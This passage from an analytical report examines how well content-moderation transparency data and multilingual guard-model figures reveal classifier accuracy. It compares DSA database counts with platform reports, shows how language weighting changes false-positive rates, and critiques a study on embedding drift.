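In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the European Commission welcomed the first standardised reports because they make it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. But volume is a poor guide to accuracy. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that finding an automated system's mistakes takes human judgment, because they can't be identified from counts of what the system did.

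Volumes by language would still be useful as weights. The EU's public database of individual moderation decisions can't supply them, because it lacks language-specific data, as *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) points out. Its totals are also unreliable. For violations of their own rules that platforms found themselves, Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' reports:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
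|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

The two columns should match, but an analyst who used the database to estimate how much harmful content each platform removes would be wrong by a factor of more than 170 for YouTube. The language figures in the platforms' own reports are a better starting point, but they count moderation measures rather than texts, and a platform may suspend an account because of many posts or none.

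### Classifiers around chatbots

Only very large platforms must report by language, and the Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists no reports from stand-alone chatbots. The public therefore learns about guard models mostly from what their developers choose to publish and what outsiders can test.

Disclosure ranges from HaloGuard 2.0, whose developers print results for every language, to OpenAI's moderation service, whose thresholds are secret.

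The two HaloGuard papers test every language on the same or nearly the same texts, so their figures are easier to compare across languages than the platforms' figures. But the test sets give each language about the same weight in the overall averages, regardless of its share of real traffic.

The choice of weights matters a great deal for HaloGuard 1.0, whose smaller version wrongly flags about three times as many harmless prompts in Hindi as in English. Its published rates give the following overall figures for three mixes of harmless prompts, of which only the first corresponds to the test set:

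| Mix of harmless prompts | Overall FPR |
|---|---|
| 17 languages in equal shares | 24% |
| 80% English, 20% other European languages | 21% |
| 60% English, 40% Hindi | 41% |

A company with many Indian users that relied on the overall average would expect about 24 false alarms per 100 harmless prompts, but it might get 41 if its prompts resemble the benchmark's. If it had the false-alarm rate for each language, it could calculate the figure for its own traffic.

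### Changes within a language

Re-weighting can't correct for a change in the scores within a language, which can happen when people start writing differently or when the developer updates the model.

A drop in accuracy caused by new phrasing can be very hard to notice. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 messages in language A of the running example, 100 of them harmful, and uses a threshold of 1.645. The classifier flags 64 harmful messages and 4,995 benign ones. Then 30% of the harmful messages switch to a new slang that the classifier barely recognises, and the mean score of those messages drops from 2 to 0.5. The classifier now catches only about 48 of the 100 harmful messages, and the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.84. But the total number of flags falls only from 5,059 to about 5,043, which is well within the ordinary random variation of about 70. Appeals wouldn't reveal the problem either,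 because nobody appeals when a harmful message stays up.

A model update can change the scores even if users write as before. Some developers save computing power by training a small classifier on a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent text. If they later update the language model but keep the old classifier, the same numbers may no longer represent the same kind of text.

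Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such a change. They trained linear classifiers to detect toxicity in English news comments, using embeddings from two Qwen models, and added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. Without noise, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90. Noise below 0.01 on their scale reduced it by less than 5%, but noise of 0.028 reduced it to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

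The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, even though its accuracy dropped to 52%. It gave the wrong answer with a confidence above 0.8 on 38% of the test comments. An operator who monitored only average confidence could easily miss a failure this severe.

The noise was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues describe. They say a level of 0.02 turns an embedding by about 1 degree, but their formula adds noise of that size to each of the embedding's 896 or more numbers. The combined noise is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6 times as long as the embedding, which turns it by about 31 degrees. By the same calculation, the classifier kept nearly all its accuracy after a turn of up to 17 degrees, so the experiment doesn't show that a tiny change can break it.

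They also report that the AUC collapsed when they moved all the embeddings in the same direction by the same amount, which is hard to explain. For a linear classifier, this should add almost the same amount to every score, like the shift between languages A and B, and barely change the ranking. This result is worth checking against the published code before anyone relies on it.

Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that training a model to follow instructions makes harmful text harder to detect from its embeddings. But the instruction-trained model had 4 billion parameters and the other had 0.6 billion, so the difference could come from size. More importantly, none of the experiments used a real update, and they acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings in other ways. Their study is a good reason to test a classifier after every update, but it doesn't show how often an update will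 break one.

Testing after an update takes little work if the developer has kept a labelled test set for each language. The texts and their labels are still valid, so the developer only has to run the texts through the new system and compare the group curves with the old ones. Testing on new slang takes more work because the old test set doesn't contain it. The developer has to collect recent messages in each language, including some that the classifier did not flag, and pay people who understand the messages to label them.
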